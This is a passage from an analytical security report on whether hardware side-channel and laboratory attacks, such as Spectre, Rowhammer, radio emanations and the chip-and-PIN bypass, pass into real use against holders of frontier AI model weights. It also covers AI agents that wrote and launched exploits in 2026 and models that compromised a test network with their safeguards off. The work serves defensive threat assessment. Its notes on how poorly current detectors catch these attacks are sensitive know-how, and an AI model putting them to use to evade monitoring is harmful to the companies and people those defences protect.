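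Ready-made Spectre code does not work on every machine. Shepherd, Brookes and Denz, in *Transient Execution and Side Channel Analysis*, took every Spectre demonstration they could find on the code-sharing site GitHub and ran it on three machines. Programs that used one method of reading the processor's cache worked perfectly on two of the machines and never on the third, which had a pre-release Intel processor. Programs that used the main alternative worked only on the third machine, and poorly. The attacking program had to share a processor core with its victim and be able to call the victim's functions with inputs the attacker chose. They concluded that an attacker with that much access would usually do better with some other way of gaining privileges.

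Their tests help explain why amateurs and ordinary criminals don't use Spectre. They are much weaker evidence about a skilled team that writes its own code for one target. L1TF Reloaded was the work of such a team, and its attack on Google's cloud seldom failed. A planner could reasonably use the GitHub results to keep the scores for OC1 and OC2 low, but would need other reasons for a low score at OC4.

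The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. It added 75 between April and June 2026. According to *What attackers actually exploited*, a review by the security company SecPod, the recurring problems were authentication failures, careless file handling, and flaws that let an attacker insert commands or code. Some of the additions had been public since 2008, so a flaw can enter the catalogue many years after its discovery. To check for changes, a planner can search the catalogue for the original Spectre and Meltdown flaws (CVE-2017-5753, CVE-2017-5715 and CVE-2017-5754) and repeat the search whenever the ratings are reviewed.

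A flaw's presence in the catalogue is good evidence that attackers have used it, but its absence is weaker evidence that they haven't. CISA lists a flaw only if it has an official identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Rowhammer doesn't fit these rules well because it is a physical weakness of many kinds of memory, often with no complete fix. The ransomware field in each entry needs similar caution. Only 14 of the 75 entries were marked as having known use in ransomware, but SecPod explains that "unknown" in that field means CISA hasn't classified the use.

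Vendors' statements also cover less than they may seem to. Cloudflare's report of no active exploitation covers one service over one period, and its reliability depends on the company's ability to detect such an attack. Google's and Amazon's monitoring, for example, missed L1TF Reloaded.

### The record for each class of attacker

Sorted by RAND's classes, the public evidence looks like this:

| Class | Emanations and sound | Deliberate hardware faults | Spectre-type attacks and Rowhammer |
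|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2: amateurs and opportunists | No documented theft | Common, but on devices the attackers own | Public test code, no confirmed victim |
| OC3: gangs and insiders | Cases of industrial espionage in a 1996 book | Commercial sale of console chips, no documented theft of data | No confirmed victim |
| OC4 and OC5: states | Strong for the early Cold War, from archives and memoirs; a general official claim from 1988 | Plausible, but no named case | No confirmed victim |

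The table classifies states by their resources today, because RAND's classes didn't exist when MI5 was recording Egyptian cipher machines. Some of those operations would have fitted a modest OC4 budget or a smaller one. They mainly needed a room near the embassy and a codebreaking agency that could use the recordings. A criminal gang could rent the room but would struggle to find the codebreakers.

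## How often do laboratory attacks pass into real use, and what decides it?

By the available counts, attackers have used between 1% and 6% of published software flaws. There is no comparable count for attacks on hardware, so planners have to reason from individual cases. In the best documented case, the payments industry dismissed an attack on bank cards in February 2010, and a gang was using it by May 2011.

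### The chip-and-PIN bypass

In late 2009, researchers at the University of Cambridge found a way to pay with a stolen chip card without knowing its PIN. When a customer types a PIN in a shop, the card usually checks it and reports the result to the terminal, but the terminal can't confirm that the result came from the card. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, 2010) describes how they put a device between the card and the terminal. The device approved any PIN the thief typed and never passed it on, so the card processed the payment as if the customer were signing instead.

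The researchers tried this with several cards at a live terminal, and the money left the account, so this was a realistic demonstration and not only a proof of concept. The parts cost about $200, not counting a laptop.

The Cambridge group told the banks about the attack in early December 2009 and went public two months later. The UK Cards Association, the banks' trade body, replied that "this complicated method will never present a real threat", according to MoneySavingExpert's *Chip and PIN fraud danger uncovered* (2010). It said anyone holding a stolen card had much simpler and safer ways to commit fraud. Another trade body, the Smart Card Alliance, argued that a thief would need a freshly stolen card each time and that a cashier would probably notice the wires running up the thief's sleeve (SecureIDNews, 2010). The Cambridge group answered on a web page, *EMV PIN verification "wedge"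 vulnerability*, that the work took only undergraduate-level electronics, and that one criminal could design the kit and others could buy it.

In May 2011, French banks noticed that thieves in Belgium were using about a dozen cards stolen in France. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues, 2015) describes the forensic examination that followed. The gang had cut the chip out of a stolen card, wired it to a programmable chip popular with hobbyists, and hidden both inside the plastic of another stolen card, so a cashier would see no wires. In slides with the same title, Ferradi reported 40 modified cards, 7,000 transactions and a net loss of under €600,000.

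The gang had also improved on the research. Its chip froze the card's count of past transactions, which stopped the terminal from checking with the bank. A card therefore kept working after its owner had reported it stolen, which overcame the Smart Card Alliance's objection about freshly stolen cards. Each card paid for about 175 purchases on average.

It's unclear whether the gang learned the attack from the Cambridge paper. Ferradi's slides describe such attackers as "well aware of academic publications", but *Just how sophisticated will card fraud techniques become?*, a post by one of the Cambridge researchers on the blog Bentham's Gaze, reports no strong evidence either way. The researchers had heard privately that their work prompted banks to start looking for signs of the attack. If the gang was already active by then, the 15 months between publication and discovery show how long detection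 took, not how long criminals needed to copy the idea.

The forensic team developed and deployed two countermeasures within a week of starting. British banks were slower. Anderson (2011), another of the discoverers, told the trade body in a letter, *Responsible disclosure and academic freedom*, that in late 2011 the attack still worked with a Barclays card in a Barclays terminal, despite an earlier partial fix.

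### Card terminals and hotel locks

The card industry had made a similar mistake before. In 2008 the same Cambridge group showed how to tap a PIN terminal and record what a customer's card sent to it. The industry's trade body said the attack was not "economically viable" for fraudsters, according to Finextra's *PIN devices vulnerable to 'tapping' attacks, researchers warn*. By 2010, criminals had carried out variants of it, according to Murdoch and colleagues. Anderson went further and said criminals were already tampering with terminals in transit through Dubai when the industry called them too unskilled. Anderson was openly quarrelling with the industry, and the prosecution in that case collapsed, so no court tested the claim.

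Two wrong predictions don't show that such predictions are usually wrong. People remember these cases because the industry was embarrassed, and nobody writes a forensic paper about a dismissed attack that criminals also ignored.

The Onity hotel lock is a useful comparison because almost everything favoured the criminals. In July 2012 Cody Brocious, a programmer, showed that a device made from about $50 of parts could open a very common Onity keycard lock. Each lock stored its own secret key, which anyone could read through a port on the underside. Brocious published the code and estimated that the flaw affected 10 million rooms. By September, thieves had broken into rooms at a Hyatt in Houston, and the hotel's operator believed they had used such a device, according to Hospitality Technology's *Locking Hack Draws Fire for Both Hotel and Vendor*.

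The worst known offender was Aaron Cashatt, a waiter and repeat offender in Arizona who learned of the flaw from television. *Inside an Epic Hotel Room Hacking Spree*, a WIRED feature republished by Pocket, reports that he built the device in a few hours and refined it until it opened about 98% of Onity locks. Police attributed 78 burglaries to him, and some estimates put the value of the stolen goods at nearly $500,000. When Onity sent hotels plastic plugs to cover the ports, Cashatt learned to get past one in about 20 seconds.

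Yet WIRED found no publicly reported cases apart from Cashatt's burglaries and a handful in Texas. Millions of doors were vulnerable and the instructions were free, but very few people became hotel burglars because of them. A planner who asks only whether an attack has been used outside the laboratory would not distinguish one offender from many.

### When states were level or ahead

Criminals need something they can sell or spend fairly soon, while states can work on an attack for years and don't have to wait for a published paper.

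Flame was espionage malware that investigators found in 2012, mostly on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It spread partly by posing as an update from Microsoft. Windows accepts an update only if it carries a valid digital signature, but the signature covers a short fingerprint of the file rather than the file itself. One of Microsoft's licensing systems still used an old fingerprinting method, MD5. Researchers had published two files with the same MD5 fingerprint in 2004. In 2008, another team ran a stronger version of the attack on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that web browsers would trust.

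Flame's makers used a similar attack to forge a Microsoft certificate. Marc Stevens, a cryptographer from the 2008 team, analysed the forged certificate and found that they had used an unpublished variant of the attack. The public demonstration had revealed the danger more than three years before investigators found Flame, but Flame's makers had their own cryptographers and hadn't simply copied it.

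Insiders knew about differential cryptanalysis about 15 years before outside researchers did. An analyst using this method encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then works out the key from the differences between the results. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it in the late 1980s. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed that the designers of the Data Encryption Standard, for decades the main US civilian cipher, had known of the method by 1974. They had strengthened the cipher against it and kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. Anyone grading attacks from published research during those years would have missed this one, even as a theoretical attack. The episode is evidence that insiders knew of the method, but whether the NSA ever used it to read anyone's messages is not public.

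Many claims that a state discovered an attack before researchers did rest on much weaker evidence than the Flame case. Researchers who found a flaw in VingCard hotel locks suggested that somebody might already have known of it, pointing to a 2010 assassination in a Dubai hotel that is widely attributed to Israeli intelligence. According to Schneier on Security's *Security Vulnerabilities in VingCard Electronic Locks*, they admitted that they didn't know whether anyone had ever used the attack. A planner should count Flame as observed use and the Dubai story as a guess.

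### The share of software flaws that attackers use

The large counts all concern software. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, compared a list of all published flaws with six and a half years of records from intrusion detectors and decoy computers. Two companies that sell this kind of data published counts for the first half of 2026: VulnCheck in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) and Flashpoint in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026).

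| Count | Period of use | Exploited flaws | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | July 2016 to December 2022 | 12,243 | All 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022 | 6.4% |
| Garrity | First half of 2026 | 495 | Flaws published in the same half-year | 1.4% |
| Flashpoint | First half of 2026 | 239 | 21,667 flaws disclosed in the same half-year | 1.1% |

The first figure is higher mainly because it covers a much longer period and includes attempts that may have failed. The companies' figures are ratios rather than true shares, because some flaws that attackers began using in 2026 were published years earlier. They are also only approximate, since one company counted about twice as many flaws used by attackers as the other did for the same six months.

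The ratio can also fall while attackers exploit more flaws. According to Garrity, it dropped from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026. In the most recent half-year, the number of exploited flaws rose by 10% and the number of published flaws by 45%. Similarly, side-channel research has produced thousands of papers, so the share of demonstrated attacks in use would be tiny even if states were using several of them.

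Public exploit code makes a flaw more likely to be exploited, but many flaws with such code are not. Jacobs and colleagues found public code for 24,133 flaws, about twice as many as were exploited in total, so attackers exploited at most about half of the flaws with code. The share is much lower for recent flaws. Flashpoint found public or working exploit code for 19% of the disclosures in its count, or about 4,100. It counted 239 exploited flaws, so fewer than 6% of those with code have been exploited so far.

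In a case-control study published in 2014, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared exploited flaws with similar flaws that attackers had left alone. Choosing flaws by their official severity score was about as useful as choosing at random. A public proof of concept was a better sign of real attacks, and an exploit's presence in criminal markets was the best of the three. In other work, they judged a proof of concept in the Exploit-DB archive a poor indicator, according to *Expected Exploitability* (2021). Both findings can hold, because a proof of concept can be a better sign than the severity score and still be wrong most of the time.

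Larger prediction models also miss many cases. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which Jacobs and colleagues helped build, uses 1,477 facts about each flaw to estimate the chance that somebody will exploit it in the next 30 days. Yet fewer than 20% of the flaws that entered CISA's catalogue had scored above 50% beforehand, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025).

### How quickly exploitation starts

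Among flaws that attackers did use, Garrity found a median of 80 days between publication and the first known exploitation in early 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. For about 23% of them, exploitation began on or before the day of publication. Google's security company Mandiant instead measures from the release of the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers in 2025 began exploiting flaws on average seven days before a patch came out. In 2018 the average was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

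These times all leave out the flaws that nobody has exploited, which are the vast majority. A company can use the times to decide how fast to patch, but a planner can't conclude from them that an attack still unused after 80 days is safe to ignore, because half of the exploited flaws took longer than the median.

### Why these figures transfer poorly to hardware

The records behind the 6.4% come mostly from devices that compare network traffic with the signatures of known attacks. These devices can't detect an antenna in the next room or an interposer under a memory module, so hardware attacks would be nearly absent from the counts whether or not anyone was using such attacks.

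The targets are also very different. A third of the exploited flaws Garrity counted were in systems for running websites, such as WordPress and its plugins. An attacker can try the same exploit remotely on thousands of websites in an afternoon. Someone reading a chip's emanations has to get close to each target and adjust the equipment to it. For this reason alone, we should expect criminals to adopt a smaller share of hardware attacks, and to adopt them more slowly.

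Slow patching, however, makes hardware attacks more likely to pass into real use. Companies can fix most software flaws within days, but hardware often stays vulnerable until somebody replaces it. The fix for Onity's locks cost customers $25 or more per lock, and many refused to pay. Years later the WIRED reporter built the same device from the same instructions and used it to open a hotel room in New York. Attackers may well have enough time to perfect a hardware attack, even if that takes long.

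The few known cases suggest no typical delay. Hotel burglars needed about two months, and the card gang was discovered after 15 months. Rowhammer has been public since 2014 and Spectre since January 2018, and neither has a confirmed victim.

### Why attackers adopt some attacks and ignore others

The card industry's arguments in 2010 were reasonable ones, and researchers have since developed versions of most of them. They fit together in a simple inequality. An attack pays if

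$$N(pg - c) > D$$

Here $N$ is the number of victims, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, $g$ is the gain from a success, $c$ is the cost of an attempt (including the risk of arrest), and $D$ is the one-off cost of turning the demonstration into a working attack. Even then, criminals will usually choose another attack if it pays better.

In the card fraud, the average gain was at most €15,000 per card, counting failures. Suppose, using invented figures, that developing the forgery cost €200,000 and that stealing and modifying each card cost €1,000. At that average gain, the gang would have broken even on its fifteenth card. Now suppose that the bank had blocked each card after five purchases of average size. The gain would have been about €430 per card, less than the cost of each card, so the gang would have lost money however many cards it used. If the invented costs are roughly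 right, freezing the transaction counter made the fraud profitable, and the industry's argument about freshly stolen cards was correct until somebody thought of freezing the counter.

The argument about simpler routes depended on those routes staying open. Murdoch and colleagues had predicted that their attack would become especially attractive once shops stopped accepting the magnetic stripe, which was easier to copy. A security improvement can therefore lead attackers to use a method they didn't need before.

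Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in 2011 that an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average. A few very rich victims don't help much if the attacker has to pay for thousands of failed attempts to find them. This explains why many possible attacks on ordinary internet users never happen. The argument hardly applies to model weights, because attackers already know which companies have the most valuable ones.

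Allodi, Massacci and Julian Williams described attackers as work-averse. A new exploit takes effort, so a criminal keeps using an old one while enough victims remain unpatched. Garrity's figures fit this well. In the first half of 2024, attackers started using 196 flaws within a month of their publication. The count was 194 a year later and about 200 in the first half of 2026, although the number of published flaws had grown sharply. Until then, at least, a shortage of flaws doesn't seem to have held attackers back.

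*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, reports something similar about attacks on machine-learning systems. Academic attacks often work by calculating the smallest change that will fool a model, but the phishing pages that got past a commercial detector mostly used cruder tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

Packaging an exploit lowers $D$ for everyone except the person who packages it. Criminals who buy a finished tool don't need to understand it, which is probably why an exploit's sale on a criminal market predicts attacks better than a public demonstration does. But the Onity case shows that a cheap tool isn't enough. Free instructions had reduced $D$ almost to nothing, but a burglar still had to walk into an occupied hotel, sell the loot and avoid prison.

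### A state after one very valuable target

For a state that wants one company's weights, $N$ is 1 and $g$ is enormous. The inequality becomes $pg > D + c$, which an attack can satisfy even if it works on only one victim. So two of the usual reasons why laboratory attacks stay in the laboratory, that they don't scale and that nobody sells them as a kit, matter very little here. If the attack also works on other companies with the same hardware, it is even more useful to the state.

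Easier routes matter more, since a state that can bribe an engineer has less reason to build an antenna. But a state can try more than one route. Suppose a model is worth $500 million to it, bribery has a 30% chance of success, and a side-channel operation has a 10% chance and would cost $8 million, which is within an OC4 budget. If the two are independent, trying both raises the overall chance from 30% to 37%. Those seven percentage points are worth $35 million, more than four times the cost of the side-channel operation.

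This changes if a clumsy attempt alerts the company. With the same invented numbers, the side-channel operation stops being worthwhile once it has more than a 20% chance of being noticed in time to stop the bribed engineer. A state should therefore favour exotic attacks that leave no trace over those that crash servers. Passive listening looks better than Rowhammer by this standard, even though Rowhammer's recent demonstrations are more impressive.

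An agency may also have a harder time finding specialists than money. It has a limited number of experts in chip emanations and may want them for military targets. An outsider can't estimate that shortage, but for OC5 it is a better reason to doubt that an attack will happen than criminals' lack of interest.

### What AI changed in 2026

AI mainly reduces $D$. Until recently, a skilled person needed days or weeks to turn a published flaw into a reliable exploit, but in 2026 AI agents did it in hours during attacks on real victims.

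On 31 August, one operator set a few hundred AI agents on PaperCut, a print-management system. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a post from the investment firm a16z that draws on figures from the security company GreyNoise, reports that the agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into a first victim in under four hours. The campaign eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. The operator used a cheap model that anyone can download. In November, Google and Mandiant described a framework that turns security patches into exploits (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*) and launches them without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

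An agent can sometimes find an exploit without seeing the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents did this when they knew only roughly what the flaw was about. This matters when a flaw leaks before its fix is ready, as the two PHP flaws of October did. Attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix, according to Ezra and Zhang, and working break-ins followed within three days. Hardware research could face the same problem. NVIDIA and the GPUThor researchers kept that attack confidential for four months, but such secrecy protects customers less if a rumour and a rented card are enough to reconstruct the attack.

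The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency said "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). So far, then, criminals have used AI to do more of what they already did, as one would expect of attackers who prefer to avoid extra work.

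A week later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the institute had planted no flaw for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run, so an OC2 attacker's budget would pay for nearly 60 runs. But the models had their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access. An ordinary criminal would have none of these advantages. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) still treated the result as a turning point.

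Exploitation looked much rarer in statistics from earlier in the year. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. But CyberScoop pointed out in *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) that the main AI bug-hunting programmes had started only in April and May. Garrity's data end in June, before the PaperCut campaign and the rise that the NCSC reported, so they are already a poor guide to the end of the year.

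None of these incidents involved a hardware attack, but AI could plausibly help with both Spectre and Rowhammer. Ready-made Spectre code failed on some machines because they needed a different way of reading the cache, and agents are good at rewriting and retesting code. They could adapt a Rowhammer exploit to another graphics card in the same way. Much of the work of extracting weights from electromagnetic recordings is computation, which an agent could run and improve.

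AI helps much less with getting access. An AI agent can't carry an antenna into a guarded building, and an attacker who needs to hammer a GDDR6 card undisturbed for four days still has to get onto the right machine and stay there. The attacks most likely to spread because of AI are therefore those that need only code running on the victim's computer. If criminals adopt any of the hardware attacks soon, they are more likely to choose Rowhammer than emanations, although a state might well prefer emanations.

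## What does it prove that no use has been reported?

A lack of reported uses is strong evidence that criminals aren't using an attack on a large scale, but weak evidence that no state has used it once or twice. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the attacker would have used the attack by now and how likely each use was to become public.

### How much to learn from silence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. Let $p$ be the chance, before anyone looks at the record, that a class of attacker uses the attack. Let $n$ be the number of times the class would have used it so far, if it uses it at all. Let $d$ be the detection probability, the chance that somebody notices and publicly reports any one use. If there are no reports, the chance that the class uses the attack becomes

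$$P(\text{use} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)^n}{p(1-d)^n + 1 - p}$$

The term $p(1-d)^n$ is the chance that the attackers use the attack and none of the uses has been publicly reported. The term $1-p$ is the chance that they don't use it, in which case there is nothing to report.

Suppose $p$ is 0.3. If the attackers would have used the attack once, with a 90% chance of it becoming public, silence lowers the 30% to about 4%. If the chance of it becoming public was only 5%, silence lowers the 30% to about 29%, and the planner has learned almost nothing. Twenty uses at 5% each leave about 13%. The table extends this to other cases, all starting from 30%:

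| Chance that one use becomes public | After 1 use | After 20 uses | After 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 5% | 29% | 13% | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 30% | 26% | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 30% | 14% |

Criminals who find a profitable technique tend to repeat it, so it is likely to be noticed eventually even if each use has only a small chance of exposing it. The gang that bypassed PIN checks on stolen bank cards made 7,000 transactions. If each had had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the method, the chance of all 7,000 going unnoticed would have been less than 0.1%. A state that wants one company's weights may need its attack to work only once, so there may be far fewer chances to detect it.

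The formula assumes that each use has its own separate chance of discovery, which is often wrong. If nobody is looking for a technique, a hundred uses can go unnoticed as easily as one. Suppose a planner thinks $d$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0, where 0 means that nobody can detect the attack. The average is still 0.05, but twenty unreported uses now lower the estimate to 19% instead of 13%, and no number of further unreported uses would bring it below about 18%. The card fraud may have gone unnoticed because nobody was looking, since the Cambridge researchers heard that banks started looking for it only because of the researchers' work.

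### What would give each attack away

A use becomes public only if somebody notices that something is wrong, works out how the attacker did it, and publishes the finding. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 20% and 50%, then $d$, the chance that a use becomes public, is only 5%, even though somebody notices something wrong in half of all cases.

Passive listening usually leaves nothing to notice, because the antenna only receives and the target's machines have nothing to log. The victim may find the equipment, as the Americans sometimes did during the Cold War, but a spy can also pack it up and leave. Most of the public evidence that such operations succeeded came out decades later. A planner should therefore set $d$ close to zero and treat a few years without reports as weak evidence that no one is using the attack.

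Attacks that read a processor's cache leave faint traces, because they change how often programs find their data there. Researchers have proposed many detectors that watch for these changes using the processor's built-in counters. *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (Kosasih, 2023) reviewed 48 papers on these detectors and found recurring problems, both in how the papers measured accuracy, speed and overhead and in their assumption of a weak attacker. Kosasih then disguised some attacks as ordinary program activity and stole data without alerting two publicly available detectors. A third detector, which Kosasih built, caught every standard demonstration attack but missed the disguised ones. An attacker can also steal as little as one bit each time the victim's program runs, which existing detectors can't catch without many false alarms. Google's and Amazon's monitoring also failed to spot L1TF Reloaded,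 so $d$ is probably low for these attacks too.

Rowhammer leaves better evidence, at least on cards with error-correcting code (ECC) switched on. When an A6000 detects an error it can't correct, it permanently retires the affected row of memory and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. According to Lin and colleagues, nine such errors in one memory bank qualify the card for return as defective, and their own attack caused 94 in four banks. But an engineer who sees these errors may conclude that the card is faulty and send it back, and nobody will record an attack. Silent corruption doesn't make the card retire any rows. With ECC off, as on the three cards the researchers rented in the cloud, the card has no error counts to inspect.

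Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks*, propose HammerWatch, a system for ordinary computer memory that uses a security chip to protect records of memory errors. An intruder who takes over the computer can suppress new records but can't secretly remove old ones. The old records are useful because an attacker normally has to search for suitable bit flips first, and the search causes errors. In a test on 20,000 simulated patterns of memory access, HammerWatch reliably distinguished hammering from normal use. This would be harder in a real data centre, where overheating and faulty parts also cause errors, and Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that malicious bit flips are difficult to tell from innocent ones.

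It is unclear how many operators look for such signs. Avadhanam's patent, *Dynamic Cloud Workload Reallocation Based on Active Security Exploits*, describes a cloud monitoring system that would distinguish sustained bit flips, which might come from Rowhammer, from transient ones. The patent is evidence that somebody designed such a system, but not that any cloud company runs it. There seems to be no public survey of what operators log or whether anyone checks those logs for signs of attack.

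An inspection can find an interposer, but the technician who installed it can remove it on the next visit. A thief who extracts an attestation key from a server bought for the purpose leaves no object at the victim's site. The developer could then discover the theft only by noticing that a machine with a valid attestation isn't what the attestation indicates.

Even when a company discovers an intrusion, it may never learn how the intruders got in. Kutscher reports that one espionage backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, but companies commonly keep their logs for only 90 days, so the evidence of the first break-in is often gone by the time anyone finds the backdoor. An incident that is already public could therefore have begun with an exotic attack that nobody identified.

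### Whether the record understates advanced attacks

RAND claims that the public record understates advanced attacks. Its best support is its experts' testimony that most of the state attacks they knew of had stayed secret. The experts could only have heard of attacks that somebody knew about, so their testimony mainly shows how seldom such knowledge is published. It leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, which would make $d$ even lower.

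RAND also states that most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and usually state-backed intruders, persist for years before discovery. But the source it cites measures how long the flaws behind exploits stay out of public knowledge. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. After initial discovery, an exploit had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile.

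These figures are good evidence that an attacker can keep a method secret for years, but they don't show how long intruders stay in a network. They also come from a single collection, which Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes as small and possibly unusual. It adds that public disclosure is an imperfect proxy for how often rival agencies find the same flaw in secret.

Kutscher reports that intruders stayed for a median of 14 days across all the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and 122 days, or about four months, in espionage cases. But investigators can only measure the intrusions they find, and the longest ones may still be going on, so the true figure for the best state operations is probably higher. RAND may well be right that it is years, but the study it cites doesn't show this.

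The lifetimes of secret software flaws do suggest caution about new attacks. Rowhammer on separate graphics cards, for example, has been public only since July 2025. If an agency can keep a hardware attack secret for about as long as a software flaw, 17 months without a report is little evidence that no one has used it.

A bigger gap in the argument is that a secret operation need not use an exotic method. Most of the attacks the experts had in mind could have started with a stolen password. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of state operations use emanations and each has a 0.1% chance of becoming public, while the other 98% use ordinary methods and each has a 10% chance. About one in 4,900 public cases would then involve emanations, compared with one in 50 of all operations. An analyst who counted only public cases would therefore underestimate emanations by a factor of nearly 100, which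 is RAND's point. But emanations would account for only 2.2% of the operations that stayed secret, hardly more than their 2% share overall, because most ordinary operations would stay secret too.

So the experts' testimony is a good reason not to trust a count of zero, but it isn't a reason to think that exotic attacks are common. Planners who can talk to people with security clearances should ask which methods the unpublished attacks used. A rough ranking of those methods, without details of any case, would be more useful than another assurance that most attacks are secret.

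### Claims that nobody can disprove

Some security specialists are uneasy about relying on secret evidence at all, because outsiders can't check it. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) describes a more general problem, which is that no amount of time without an attack proves a system is secure, although one successful attack proves it is insecure. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that somebody will eventually guess it.

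As a result, security measures tend to accumulate. A new attack, or just speculation about one, can justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify removing one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. A user with 100 accounts and 40 random bits per password would have to remember as much as someone who memorised the first 1,362 digits of pi.

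The same problem appears in Bayes' rule when $d$ is zero, because the result is then always $p$, however large $n$ is. A planner who assumes that the best attackers never get caught will therefore keep the same estimate no matter how much time passes without a report.

RAND's defenders have a good answer to this, and part of it comes from Herley, who accepts that an untestable measure may still be valuable and that neglecting any defence might be an unacceptable risk for very high-value targets, which frontier weights surely are. Comparing companies with and without a defence wouldn't show whether it works, because there are far too few frontier developers. In Herley's example, if an attack hits one user in a million each year, testing a countermeasure would take millions of users and several years.

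Herley considers waste less serious when a measure takes a lot of money or effort once and little afterwards. Shielding a room is mostly a one-off expense, while a rule can slow down every researcher every day. It therefore makes sense to ask for better evidence before adopting such a rule than before shielding a room.

RAND's defenders could adopt Herley's remedy, which is to state the conditions under which a claim would turn out to be wrong, without giving up much. No test can refute the claim that "a sufficiently motivated attacker could read our keys by radio", because anyone can reply that the attacker in the test wasn't motivated enough. A red team could, however, test the claim that "a team in the car park with $10,000 of equipment could recover a key from this rack within a week". RAND's classes of attacker already go some way towards this, since they include budgets and numbers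 of people. A failed attack would refute only the specific claim and wouldn't rule out every possible radio attack, but it would give the planner a reason to lower a score.

A company can learn more from a future lack of reported attacks on its own machines if it improves its logs and inspects the machines regularly. If $p$ is 0.3 and $d$ is 0.05, the lack of a report after five possible uses still leaves a 25% chance that the attack was used. If better logs and inspections raise $d$ to 0.5, that chance falls to about 1%. These measures work much better for detecting Rowhammer than for detecting an antenna across the street.

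*Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. This works for claims that a defence is sufficient, because one successful attack refutes them, but not for claims that a defence is necessary, which are the kind that worries Herley.

In the lecture slides *Every Threat Model is Wrong*, Gruss advises people to think about what would be a problem rather than what they expect to happen. Taken alone, this advice is open to Herley's objection, because almost anything would be a problem. But Gruss also recommends separating the threats that people aim to defend against from those they don't know how to handle. This lets a planner admit that the company has no defence against an attack without pretending that the attack is unlikely.

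### Failed attacks that nobody publishes

A lack of reports can make planners underrate an attack, but the research literature can make them overrate it, because researchers seldom write a paper whose only result is that an attack didn't work. Suppose 20 teams try the same attack on 20 different machines and four succeed. If only those four publish, readers see a success rate of 100% when the true rate was 20%.

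Nobody seems to have counted the abandoned attempts, so the size of this bias is unknown. The closest evidence is Kosasih's review, which found over-optimistic results in papers about detectors rather than attacks. Overstated detector results would lead planners to set $d$ too high and read too much into the absence of reports, whereas overstated attack results would lead them to set $p$ too high.

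Papers that report successful attacks do sometimes report failures too, as when the Toronto researchers found no bit flips on cards with high-bandwidth memory. But a failure can be hard to interpret. In *Are We Susceptible to Rowhammer?*, Cojocar, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested 42 ways of hammering ordinary memory on a major cloud provider's servers, including methods from earlier research. Most of the earlier methods reached at most half the highest possible rate, and the best fell a third short of it. If one of them produced no bit flips, the memory might have been safe or the test might have been too weak. Cojocar and colleagues also warned that, with no sign of real attacks, people could easily dismiss Rowhammer as a threat.

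The literature probably overstates how reliably a published attack works on a machine the researchers didn't choose, and it can badly understate what a better method for the same attack will do a year later, as happened with Rowhammer on graphics cards.

A planner can correct for some of this by checking how many attempts and devices are behind a result. The many attempts behind L1TF Reloaded and the many cards behind GDDRHammer justify a higher $p$ than a single success on a single device would. For rare attacks by states, such checks are more useful than another search through incident reports. With one use and a $d$ of 0.05, the absence of reports lowers a $p$ of 0.3 only to 0.29. If a closer look at the experiments first lowers $p$ to 0.1, the final estimate is just under 0.1.

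## How do existing rating schemes score an attack that is demonstrated but not observed?

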